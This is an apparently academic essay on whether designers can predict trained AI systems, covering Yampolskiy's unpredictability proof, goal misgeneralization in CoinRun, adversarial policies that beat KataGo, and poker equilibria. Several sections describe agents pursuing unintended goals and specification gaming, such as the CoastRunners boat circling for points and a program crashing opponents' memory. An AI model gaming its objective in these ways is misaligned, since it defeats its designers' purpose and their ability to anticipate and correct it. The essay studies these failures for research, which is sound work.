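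A system can surprise its designers without being cleverer than they are. It may search a part of a rich domain that people find hard to explore, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Marks's self-sacrificing dweebs, for example, surprised two engineers without being better than them at anything much. Vinge's principle therefore covers only one of several causes of surprise, and designers cannot avoid surprises merely by keeping a system less capable than themselves.

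Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of uncontainability, in which a system uses facts we don't know to make plans that we could not recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a good way to cool a house. This limits how much designers can learn by inspecting outputs before use, because a reviewer who can't tell why a plan would work may also fail to see what else it would do.

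Even so, people can rule some things out and infer others. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that we know chemistry well enough to rule out even an arbitrarily clever agent turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Because we can know something about behaviour without knowing the final aim, the view allows more foresight than its usual slogan about aims and moves suggests.

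### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turns Vinge's principle into a formal claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person.

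The proof shows at most that nobody can predict every decision. People may still be able to predict most of them. A club player can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, although she could not play like a grandmaster. But even if she foresees 38 of his 40 moves, the other two may be the ones that beat her. Yampolskiy allows for partial prediction when he says that statistical prediction can still do better than random guessing.

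Moreover, making the same decisions as a program implies being as smart as it only if time and equipment don't count. One reader of Arbital's entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. Suppose a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes. A person who took one second over each position would need about 570 years. She could in principle predict the move, but few people would call her as good at chess as the program. Someone who ran a copy of the program on an equally fast computer would have the move in three minutes without needing to know any chess.

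Arbital's version avoids the difficulty because it covers only prediction without a machine's help. Yampolskiy's proof has no such condition, so as it stands it does not rule out prediction by someone with a copy of the system and enough time to run it. The proof therefore supports the claim that people cannot predict a system's behavior unaided much better than it supports the claim that nobody can find out in advance what the system will do.

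Yampolskiy has since acknowledged some of these limits in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy 2021), a survey of such theorems. The survey says that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and doesn't exclude predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful. It leaves open how much predictability is enough. That question matters more to designers than the theorem does, since they seldom need to know every move.

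Yampolskiy also suggests measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", or how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Deep Blue's sacrifice raised the probability that the move was strong from 10 to 85 per cent, a change of about 2.2 bits on the usual measure. RandomBlue's sacrifice was just as improbable but did not change that belief, so the measure separates skill from noise quite well in this example. Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the observer. This is harder to accept, because the dweebs surprised their designers without any such gap.

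### Rice's theorem and irreducibility in a finite system

Yampolskiy also draws support from Rice's theorem, which concerns predicting what programs do. It extends Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever finish. If somebody had a checker that could tell whether any given program would ever print "checkmate", they could take any program, suppress its own printing, and make it print "checkmate" when it finishes. The checker would then show whether the original program ever finishes, so by Turing's proof no such checker can exist.

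This argument applies only to programs that might run forever. A chess program that has to move within three minutes always finishes, and so does a neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. Anyone can find out what such a system does with a given input by running it. If the number of possible inputs is finite, they could in principle try them all and learn whether the system ever produces a particular output.

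Designers can easily know in advance what a fixed noughts-and-crosses program will do. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that they can verify such a program from its source code, and he considers the control of deterministic systems solvable in theory. But a system that reads passages of 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, far too many to test one by one. The difficulty for designers of a fixed, finite system is therefore the amount of computation required, which Rice's theorem does not address. They can sometimes avoid exhaustive testing by proving a property from the system's structure, as when they show that a Go program can output only moves on a Go board.

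Computational irreducibility rules out shortcuts for predicting what a program will do, but someone with a faster computer could still run the steps ahead of time. Irreducibility is also hard to establish. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that Wolfram's belief that most complex automata are irreducible rests on numerical experiments. Complexity alone is not a good reason to assume that a particular chess program or neural network is irreducible.

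Israeli and Goldenfeld group an automaton's cells into blocks. They accept the coarse description only if running the full automaton and then grouping the cells gives the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the simpler rule. Some of the details that drop out have no effect on what happens later. Others have effects that may spread without limit through the automaton, but all the resulting histories look the same once the cells are grouped.

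Similarly, in chess, choosing one winning move over another may change every later position but not the result. However, we can predict each of the simpler automaton's coarse states by applying a rule to the one before it, whereas we cannot predict who will win a chess game from the fact that White is ahead unless we also know how well each side plays.

Predictions about a gas have yet another basis. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ molecules of air. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can still predict the air pressure in the room because the irregular motions of so many molecules average out. Averaging over Deep Blue's possible moves would not let us predict that it will win, as RandomBlue shows.

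The automata are therefore no evidence that any particular outcome of a trained system is predictable. The method sometimes failed even on automata, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not tell whether it failed because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason.

### Opponents who learn to predict each other

Vinge's principle concerns predicting a stronger player, but prediction can also fail between equals. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows this with the game of matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, each chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each player can then correctly predict the probabilities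 of the other's choices but not the next choice.

Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks and drinks, so that each player's gains and losses depend on tastes the other doesn't know. Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds and A expects tails next. A plays tails to match. But if B predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. They can both predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.

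A rational player chooses at random only if she values both options equally. Suppose B values each win at 1 and each loss at −1, and believes that A will play heads with probability *p*. Heads is then worth 1 − 2*p* to her and tails is worth 2*p* − 1, so she is indifferent only if *p* is exactly 0.5. If she instead values the Coke she wins by playing tails against heads at 1.1, tails is worth 2.1*p* − 1, and she is indifferent only if *p* is about 0.488.

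B bases her forecast on the rounds played so far, so at any point it can take only a finite number of values. But her tastes could have been anything within a continuous range, so the probability that her forecast exactly matches the value her tastes require is zero.

This argument covers players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn from each other's actions. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is nearly the other's loss and every equilibrium strategy uses all available actions. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero over time.

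This can happen even when neither player is cleverer than the other, so superior intelligence is not the only obstacle to prediction. But the theorem is about players who know only each other's actions and have to respond to them. A designer can often read the program, knows its payoffs, and need not take part in the game. If the system no longer changes after training, it also cannot adapt to the designer's forecasts. The theorem is more relevant to two systems that keep learning from each other.

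Even then, an outside observer may find regularities that the players cannot use. In ordinary matching pennies, if each player assumes the other will keep choosing heads as often as before and plays the best reply, the long-run frequencies of their choices approach the equilibrium. This does not mean either has learned to predict the other's next choice. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that economic rationality would make some aspects of competing superintelligences' behaviour predictable. Foster and Young's theorem is compatible with that suggestion if the predictable aspects are long-run averages, but it is a good reason not to expect rational competitors to foresee each other's next moves.

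### What the prediction assumes about the aim

In the airport example, Read the Sequences says explicitly that the passenger's prediction depends on knowing that her friend wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it. If he secretly meant to take her to the harbour, his skill would make it just as certain that they would arrive there. The early turns might not reveal the difference, since both routes could begin along the same roads.

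Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations and how it chose among them, and Arbital argues that this justified their belief that it would play to win. The designers of a trained system know the training objective, but they do not write the numbers that determine the system's choices. They can reason about it as Deep Blue's programmers did only if training has produced a system that pursues that objective. If it pursues a different aim, which its designers did not choose, a surprising move may still be a sign that it is about to achieve that aim.

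## The view that training does not settle what a system pursues

Training scores what a system does and cannot directly score its aim. Some writers conclude that designers can know exactly what they rewarded and still not know what the trained system will pursue.

The argument for this view mostly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system could meet, but it tests the policy only in the situations that come up. Suppose there are 20 possible situations with two possible actions in each, and training covers 15 of them. If only one action earns the reward in each of the 15, a policy with a perfect score must choose that action every time, but it can do anything in the other five situations. There are 2⁵, or 32, such policies,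 and all score equally on the training objective. A designer who knows the objective and all the data still doesn't know which of these policies training will produce.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies this reasoning to goals. It describes a hypothetical system that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so pursuing doors and pursuing red objects earn the same score. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the system may go to a door or to a red object, and its training record is consistent with either.

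More varied mazes would separate these two goals, but sometimes the data already show which goal is rewarded and training cannot use that information. Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else lights it, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A system that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that the reward depends on the lamp, but training cannot use this to choose between the systems because it selects them by their outputs, which are the same.

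Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with networks that contain a search of their own, in which the network compares possible plans and picks the one that does best by some internal measure. They do not think every trained system is like this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but it isn't pursuing anything. For a network that does search, they summarise training in two lines, which look like this if *θ* stands for the network's weights and *π* for a policy:

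*θ*\* = argmax over *θ* of E[*O*(training)(*π*_θ)]

*π*_θ = argmax over *π* of E[*O*(learned)(*π* | *θ*)]

In the first line, training searches for the weights whose policy has the highest expected score on the training objective. In the second, the policy is the one that best achieves the learned goal, which is what the system actually pursues. The learned goal affects the expected score only through the policy, so training cannot select between two learned goals that lead to the same actions.

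This is an idealisation, and the more general argument does not assume that a game-playing network contains a search. In the experiments below, a "learned goal" is the goal that best fits what a system does across many situations.

### What reward does to a system

Reward can shape a policy without being anything the system aims at, so a reinforcement learner does not necessarily try to maximise its reward, although people often say that it does. If it always did, the training objective would determine what it pursues. In Michie's matchbox machine, for example, the extra beads after a win make the same moves more likely, but no bead or box stands for winning. If the operator stops adding beads, the machine keeps choosing moves with the odds it had when he stopped.

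Similarly, if a robot earns a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever calculations led it to do so. Those calculations may track the rubbish, the reward, or anything else that went with both. Training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, so the selection doesn't show which of these the robot pursues.

This conclusion is disputed. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer TurnTrout, who argues that reward becomes a system's target only under assumptions too narrow to fit more powerful future learners. It also cites gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

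The disagreement is partly about which algorithms matter. For some learning methods, theorems guarantee that a learner will reach a policy that earns the maximum reward if it tries every action in every situation often enough. Trying everything this often is practical in noughts and crosses, though several policies may tie for the maximum. In programs with a hand-written search, such as Deep Blue, the designers partly coded the aim of winning themselves. The argument that training does not settle what a system pursues is strongest for a network that turns each input straight into an action and meets only a small part of its world in training.

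### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested such a network on CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. They trained the agent (the term for a system that acts in an environment) on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

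When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had not lost its skill. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system remains capable in unfamiliar situations but pursues something other than its training objective.

This behaviour fits a goal of running to the right, but it also fits a goal of reaching the end wall. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, which is good evidence that the wall was not its goal. However, the network also had a second part, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the training of the part that chose actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The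 two parts were trained together on the same reward but had come to track different things, and neither part tracked the coin.

Even "run to the right" is only an approximation. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have with an invisible coin, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

Small changes to the training levels made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Before this change, always running right had earned the same reward as going for the coin. Afterwards it earned at most 0.2 points less per level on average, since it still earned 10 points in the other 98 per cent of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on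 to collect coins placed anywhere.

So designers can often correct a learned goal with little effort if they know which feature of the training data to vary. In a related experiment, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. Somewhat to their surprise, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

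In another maze, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour and shape had both predicted the reward perfectly during training, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer either.

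A last experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal does not perfectly match the right one in training. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

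A wrong goal can be hard to tell from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how well a path fits some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary rule that pursues nothing. They tried this on a small grid, using paths they had written themselves. Their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed when it led reliably to the target's former location, and about 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so in CoinRun the diagnosis depends on judgement and follow-up tests such as the permeable wall.

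### Beating a superhuman Go program

The CoinRun agents were small, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for gaps in KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to choose the next move.

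The researchers trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only ordinary moves, but it could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to a position. The first adversary they trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

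Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. It won over 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72 per cent even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

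Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but the adversary beats KataGo, which is far stronger than the best professionals, and those professionals would easily beat an amateur. So no single ranking of Go players by strength reliably predicts who will win. That weakens Arbital's claim that the more confident we are of a program's strength, the surer we can be of the result. The claim is still a good guide to games against ordinary opponents, but it fails against an opponent trained to find the program's mistakes.

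Self-play did not remove such weaknesses from KataGo, though a designer relying on theory might have expected it to. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but KataGo trained on a finite number of games against an opponent with the same blind spot.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether designers could repair the weakness once they knew about it. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But further training of the adversary, using 8 per cent of the defence's computation, raised its win rate from zero to 92 per cent. Tseng and colleagues also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program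 on a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

The results depend heavily on how much the defending program searches. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI, gives the figure for the December 2023 network at the highest level of search.

| Defending program | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
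| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by the same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

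The defences partly worked, because new attacks took more compute to develop and defending against any one fixed attack took little. But every program still lost to some new attacker, usually one using another variant of the ring. People see only subtle differences between the variants and find them about equally easy to answer, so the defended networks had not learned what a novice learns from one explanation.

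It is less clear that KataGo had learned the wrong goal. One could say that it pursues positions its network rates highly, which usually lead to a win, or that it pursues winning but misjudges rings. Both descriptions fit every game it has played. The second seems more natural, because KataGo's designers wrote the search and trained the network's estimates on who won. The attacks are therefore strong evidence that excellent results in training leave much of a system's behaviour undetermined, but weak evidence that training gives systems unintended aims.

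### When the score itself is badly written

A different failure can look very similar from outside. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are meant to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a system trained to score points in the game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

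This is specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that satisfies the objective as written but not its purpose. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from their own cases by the score. The boat scored very well on the objective its designers wrote, while the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin was moved, even though nothing was wrong with its objective.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects many examples of specification gaming. In one, students entered programs in a contest at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program, produced by an evolutionary search, won games by playing moves very far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. The winning program made only legal moves, but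 it won because of how the other programs used memory. This is a modest real example of what Yudkowsky imagined, a program that beats its opponent through the hardware.

Predicting the two failures takes different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knew where the CoastRunners targets were and how quickly they reappeared could have predicted that circling would score higher than racing. The objective and the game contained the necessary information, as the score did for Marks's swarm, but the designers had not worked out its consequences. Studying the CoinRun objective could not have shown that the agent would run past the coin, because in the training levels the objective rewards going to the coin and running to the end of the level equally. To predict that, a designer has to know something about how networks learn.

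### The reply from learning biases

Hubinger and colleagues argue that where many goals fit the training data, there are many more ways to learn a wrong goal than the right one, so most systems that do well in training will have a wrong one. Critics object that this only counts the possibilities, which is a poor guide to what will happen because training does not produce them with roughly equal probability.

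One reason is that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same policy. A simple policy tends to have far more such settings than a complicated one, so training finds it more easily. Hubinger and colleagues themselves cite evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions even when training does not penalise complexity.

If 1,000 policies fit the training data perfectly and training is equally likely to produce each, designers who intended one of them have a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it. If instead each extra bit needed to describe a policy halves its chance, an intended policy ten bits shorter than each of the others has a chance of about 51 per cent, and one ten bits longer has a chance of about one in a million. The number of policies is the same in all three cases, so it cannot by itself determine the chance of getting the intended one.

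The experiments support the critics. Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated their training runs with different random starting points. If training picked more or less arbitrarily among the policies that fit, those runs should have produced different goals. They concluded that the result depends mostly on the biases of the network and the training method. Wang and colleagues' Go attack also worked against several other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Separate teams had trained these programs, and an arbitrary process is unlikely to have given them all the same weakness.

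But a bias towards simple policies does not guarantee that training will produce the intended one. Running right is probably easier to learn than finding a coin, which is likely why the agent learned it. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be common because there are so many wrong goals that some will usually be simpler than the right one. Their argument can still be made as a claim about which goals are simple, but it now needs evidence about particular tasks and networks.

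Designers also need to know what a bias is before they can use it to predict a system, and their record of identifying biases is mixed. Langosco and colleagues expected learned goals to rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or to provide more frequent feedback, and the keys fit that description. Two years earlier, another researcher had proposed the experiment with keys and chests as a way to produce a wrong goal, and so had roughly foreseen the result. Yet the persistence of the cheese-seeking agent surprised the people who trained it. KataGo's developer suggested that the program misjudged rings because its type of network examines the board in small patches. That was a reasonable guess, but the vision transformer, which doesn't work this way, lost to rings too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves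 exactly as it does.

Designers can also change the biases. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard agent with one that used a different learning algorithm. Both were trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, but the second agent also went on learning in the altered levels, without information about reward there. The paper reports that this agent generalised to the coin. The difference between the two agents did not come from the rewards, but it is hard to say how much came from the algorithm and how much from seeing the altered levels.

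### What evidence would decide between them

Both sides agree that the objective alone does not determine the policy. They disagree about whether the objective, the data and what we know of learning biases are together enough to predict it. Researchers could test this by writing down, before training, which of several goals they expect a system to learn, then training many copies and testing them where those goals call for different actions. In the yellow line case, for example, someone who understood the biases should be able to say in advance whether an agent will follow colour or shape, and to make the same kind of prediction for a new pair of features or a larger network.

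If copies trained in the same way learned different goals, the argument from underdetermination would hold in its strongest form, because even perfect knowledge of the biases would give designers only the probability of each goal. If the copies learned the same goal and researchers had named it beforehand, the reply would have succeeded for that kind of system. Most existing results fall between these cases, because the systems behaved consistently but people explained the behaviour only afterwards. These results are better evidence that biases exist than that designers know them well enough to make predictions.

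Such a test also requires situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions, and these can be hard to find. Nobody found the ring attack by watching KataGo play itself, for example. More recent work has tried to make the search less demanding or more systematic. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations that a game-playing system handles badly. Unlike the Go attacks, it does not require training an adversary.

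*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that learn chess by predicting the next move in a sequence. These networks learn the rules from examples, so they can output an illegal move. Checking every legal sequence would take far too long, so an adversary plays against the network, choosing legal moves that make it as uncertain or as likely to err as possible. A single illegal reply proves that the network has not learned the rules exactly. If the adversary gets no illegal reply, the network may have learned the rules, or the adversary may have missed a game that would produce one.

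## Poker programs: what their builders knew before play

Self-play would have given KataGo an unbeatable strategy only in theory, but programs for small forms of poker do reach one or come very close. Their builders can then prove the fewest chips a program will win, or the most it will lose, on average against any opponent. This makes poker a good test of what designers can learn from a training objective, because they can know this worst-case average without knowing how the program will play.

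### A game with three cards

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to a game small enough for him to solve by hand. In the usual modern version, the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip, the ante, into the pot and draw a card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (passes without betting). If he bets, the second player can call by adding a chip, or fold and lose her ante. If he checks, she can check or bet, and if she bets, he has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

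A player should never call with J, which cannot win, and never fold K, which cannot lose. The other decisions are less obvious. In equilibrium, the players bet and call with these probabilities:

| Card | First player opens with a bet | First player checks, then calls a bet | Second player bets after a check | Second player calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | *a* | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
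| K | 3*a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first player can choose any *a* from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one equilibrium strategy.

These probabilities make each player indifferent between the options at the difficult decisions. Suppose the second player holds Q and faces a bet. The first player bets K three times as often as J, so the bet is a bluff one time in four. If the second player calls, she wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 1. If she folds, she also loses 1.

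Now suppose she holds J and he has checked. If she also checks, she loses 1 chip. If she bluffs against Q, she does 2 chips better than that when he folds and 1 chip worse when he calls, so her average gain is 2(2/3 − *a*) − (*a* + 1/3), or 1 − 3*a*. If she bluffs against K, she does 1 chip worse, and he checks K with probability 1 − 3*a*. The gain and the loss cancel, so she cannot profit by bluffing more or less often.

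Against her strategy, the first player loses 1 chip on average when he holds J, loses 1/3 when he holds Q, and wins 7/6 when he holds K. These average to a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand, or about 100 chips in 1,800 hands, whatever *a* is.

A designer can therefore work out from the rules what a perfect player will earn before writing the program. The designer can also work out that a perfect second player will bluff, and how often. If it never bluffed, the first player could fold Q whenever it bet, and would win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

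But the designer cannot know whether the program will bluff in a given hand. Even someone who has read the whole program and can see that it holds J can say only that it will bluff with probability 1/3. Because an opponent could profit from any fixed pattern in these choices, training the program to win chips favours a strategy whose individual bets are hard to predict.

The training objective also does not determine *a*. A first player with *a* = 0 never opens with a bet, while one with *a* = 1/3 does so in four hands out of nine. Both play perfectly, but they profit from different mistakes. If the second player wrongly calls every bet with J, the first player's average result is −1/18 + *a*/2, which is −1/18 when *a* is 0 and 1/9 when *a* is 1/3. If her only mistake is to bet Q after every check, the first player's average result is 1/9 when *a* is 0 and −1/18 when *a* is 1/3. An objective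 that counts only chips won against perfect play gives a designer no reason to expect one of these players over the other.

Kuhn notes that so much freedom is unusual. If the bet is slightly smaller than the ante, the first player has a single best strategy, in which he always bets K. If it is slightly larger, his best strategy is never to open with a bet. But training usually stops at an approximate equilibrium, which restores much of the freedom. If the bet is 0.99 of the ante, a first player who never opens with a bet can still guarantee a result within about 0.001 chips per hand of the best possible. A training run that stops with a larger error than that could produce either this player or one who opens with a bet in four hands out of nine.

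### How regret leads to an equilibrium

Larger games are too big to solve by hand, so programs learn them by playing against themselves. The usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced in 2007. Regret here is just a number. It is how much more a player would have won per round, on average, by using the best single strategy throughout instead of the strategies it actually used:

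*R* = (1/*T*) · max over *s* of Σ [*u*(*s*, *o*ₜ) − *u*(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ)]

In this formula, *T* is the number of rounds, *s*ₜ and *o*ₜ are the player's and the opponent's strategies in round *t*, and *u* is the player's expected winnings.

The program keeps a running total for each action in each situation the player can tell apart, such as holding Q and facing a bet, because there are far too many whole strategies to compare. After each round, it adds to each total how much better or worse that action would have done than the current strategy in that situation. It weights this amount by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to the situation if the player tried to reach it, which is why the regret is called counterfactual. In the next round, it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their totals, ignoring negative ones. If no total is positive, it chooses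 among all the actions with equal probability.

For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn's game holds Q and faces a bet, and both players start by choosing at random. The first player bets J as often as K, so calling is worth 0, folding is worth −1, and the second player's current strategy of doing each half the time is worth −0.5. The total for calling becomes +0.5 and the total for folding −0.5, so she always calls in the next round. If the first player has meanwhile switched to betting every K and no J, calling now loses 2 and folding loses 1. The total for folding rises by 1 and the total for calling does not change, so both are +0.5 and she goes back to calling half the time. The weight is 1/6 in both rounds, so it does not affect the proportions. Her strategy may keep swinging, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium rate of one call in three.

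Zinkevich and colleagues rely on a known theorem about two-player games in which one player's winnings are the other's losses. If both players' average regret is below *ε*, their average strategies form a 2*ε*-equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than 2*ε* by changing strategy while the other does not.

To see why, let *v* be the first player's average winnings per round during training. Because his regret is below *ε*, no single strategy would have won him more than *v* + *ε* per round against the strategies the second player used. Playing against each of her strategies in turn gives the same average result as playing against their average, so no strategy wins more than *v* + *ε* against her average strategy. Her regret is also below *ε*, so by the same reasoning no strategy of hers can hold his average strategy below *v* − *ε*. When both play their average strategies, he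 therefore wins at least *v* − *ε* and could not get more than *v* + *ε* by switching, so he would gain at most 2*ε*. The same argument applies to her.

The remaining question is how fast regret falls. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player who follows the method has

*R* ≤ *D* · *N* · √*A* / √*T*

where *D* is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payoffs, *N* is the number of situations the player can tell apart, and *A* is the largest number of actions available in any of them. In Kuhn's game these are 4, 6 and 2, so regret is at most about 33.9/√*T*. A designer can promise regret below 0.01 chips after about 11.5 million rounds, and has to quadruple the number of rounds to halve the limit.

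In practice the method does much better than its general bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues used it on a simplified version of two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The simplified game had about 57 million situations. After 2 billion rounds, the general bound still allowed regret about a thousand times larger than the whole range of payoffs. The researchers derived a tighter bound for poker and also measured the strategy's exploitability, which is how much it loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. Within the simplified game, this was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is the fixed bet in the first two betting rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

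By 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta had almost completely solved the full game of two-player limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, took more than 900 processor-years of computing and 11 terabytes of storage. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it on average. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. Cepheus's builders know that this limit holds for any future opponent, although they do not know how any particular hand will go.

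### Winning programs with large weaknesses

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit game. Until 2017 the builders of the best programs solved a much smaller game instead. They grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, and ran regret minimisation on the result. When an opponent made a bet that was not in the smaller game, the program treated it as the most similar bet that was.

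These programs played each other in an annual competition, and in 2016 the winner of each match between the top three won by fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated how much a well-informed opponent could win from such programs. They built a player that could look up the strategy of the program it faced. After every action, this player used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hand the program might hold. It then chose the action with the best expected result, assuming nobody would bet again. Because this crude method is still a legal strategy, an opponent using the best strategy against the program would win at least as much.

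The crude player won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every competition program it was tested against, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. The programs would have lost far less by folding every hand. That would have lost them an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because they would have given up one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others. They lost this heavily even though their builders had trained them successfully and they beat most of their rivals.

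Programs that did better in the competition were not always less exploitable. Slumbot beat a program called Act1 there, but Lisý and Bowling won more from Slumbot than from Act1. KataGo's results against other players had been misleading in the same way.

Most of the weakness came from grouping hands. Lisý and Bowling still won heavily when their player used only bets that the program was almost certainly prepared for. They then tested a large program that did not group hands but was prepared for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and betting everything. Against an opponent limited to those actions, it could lose at most 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. Against one that could also use other bet sizes, it lost at least 2,403. A builder who had measured only the first figure would have badly underestimated the program's losses against unfamiliar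 bets.

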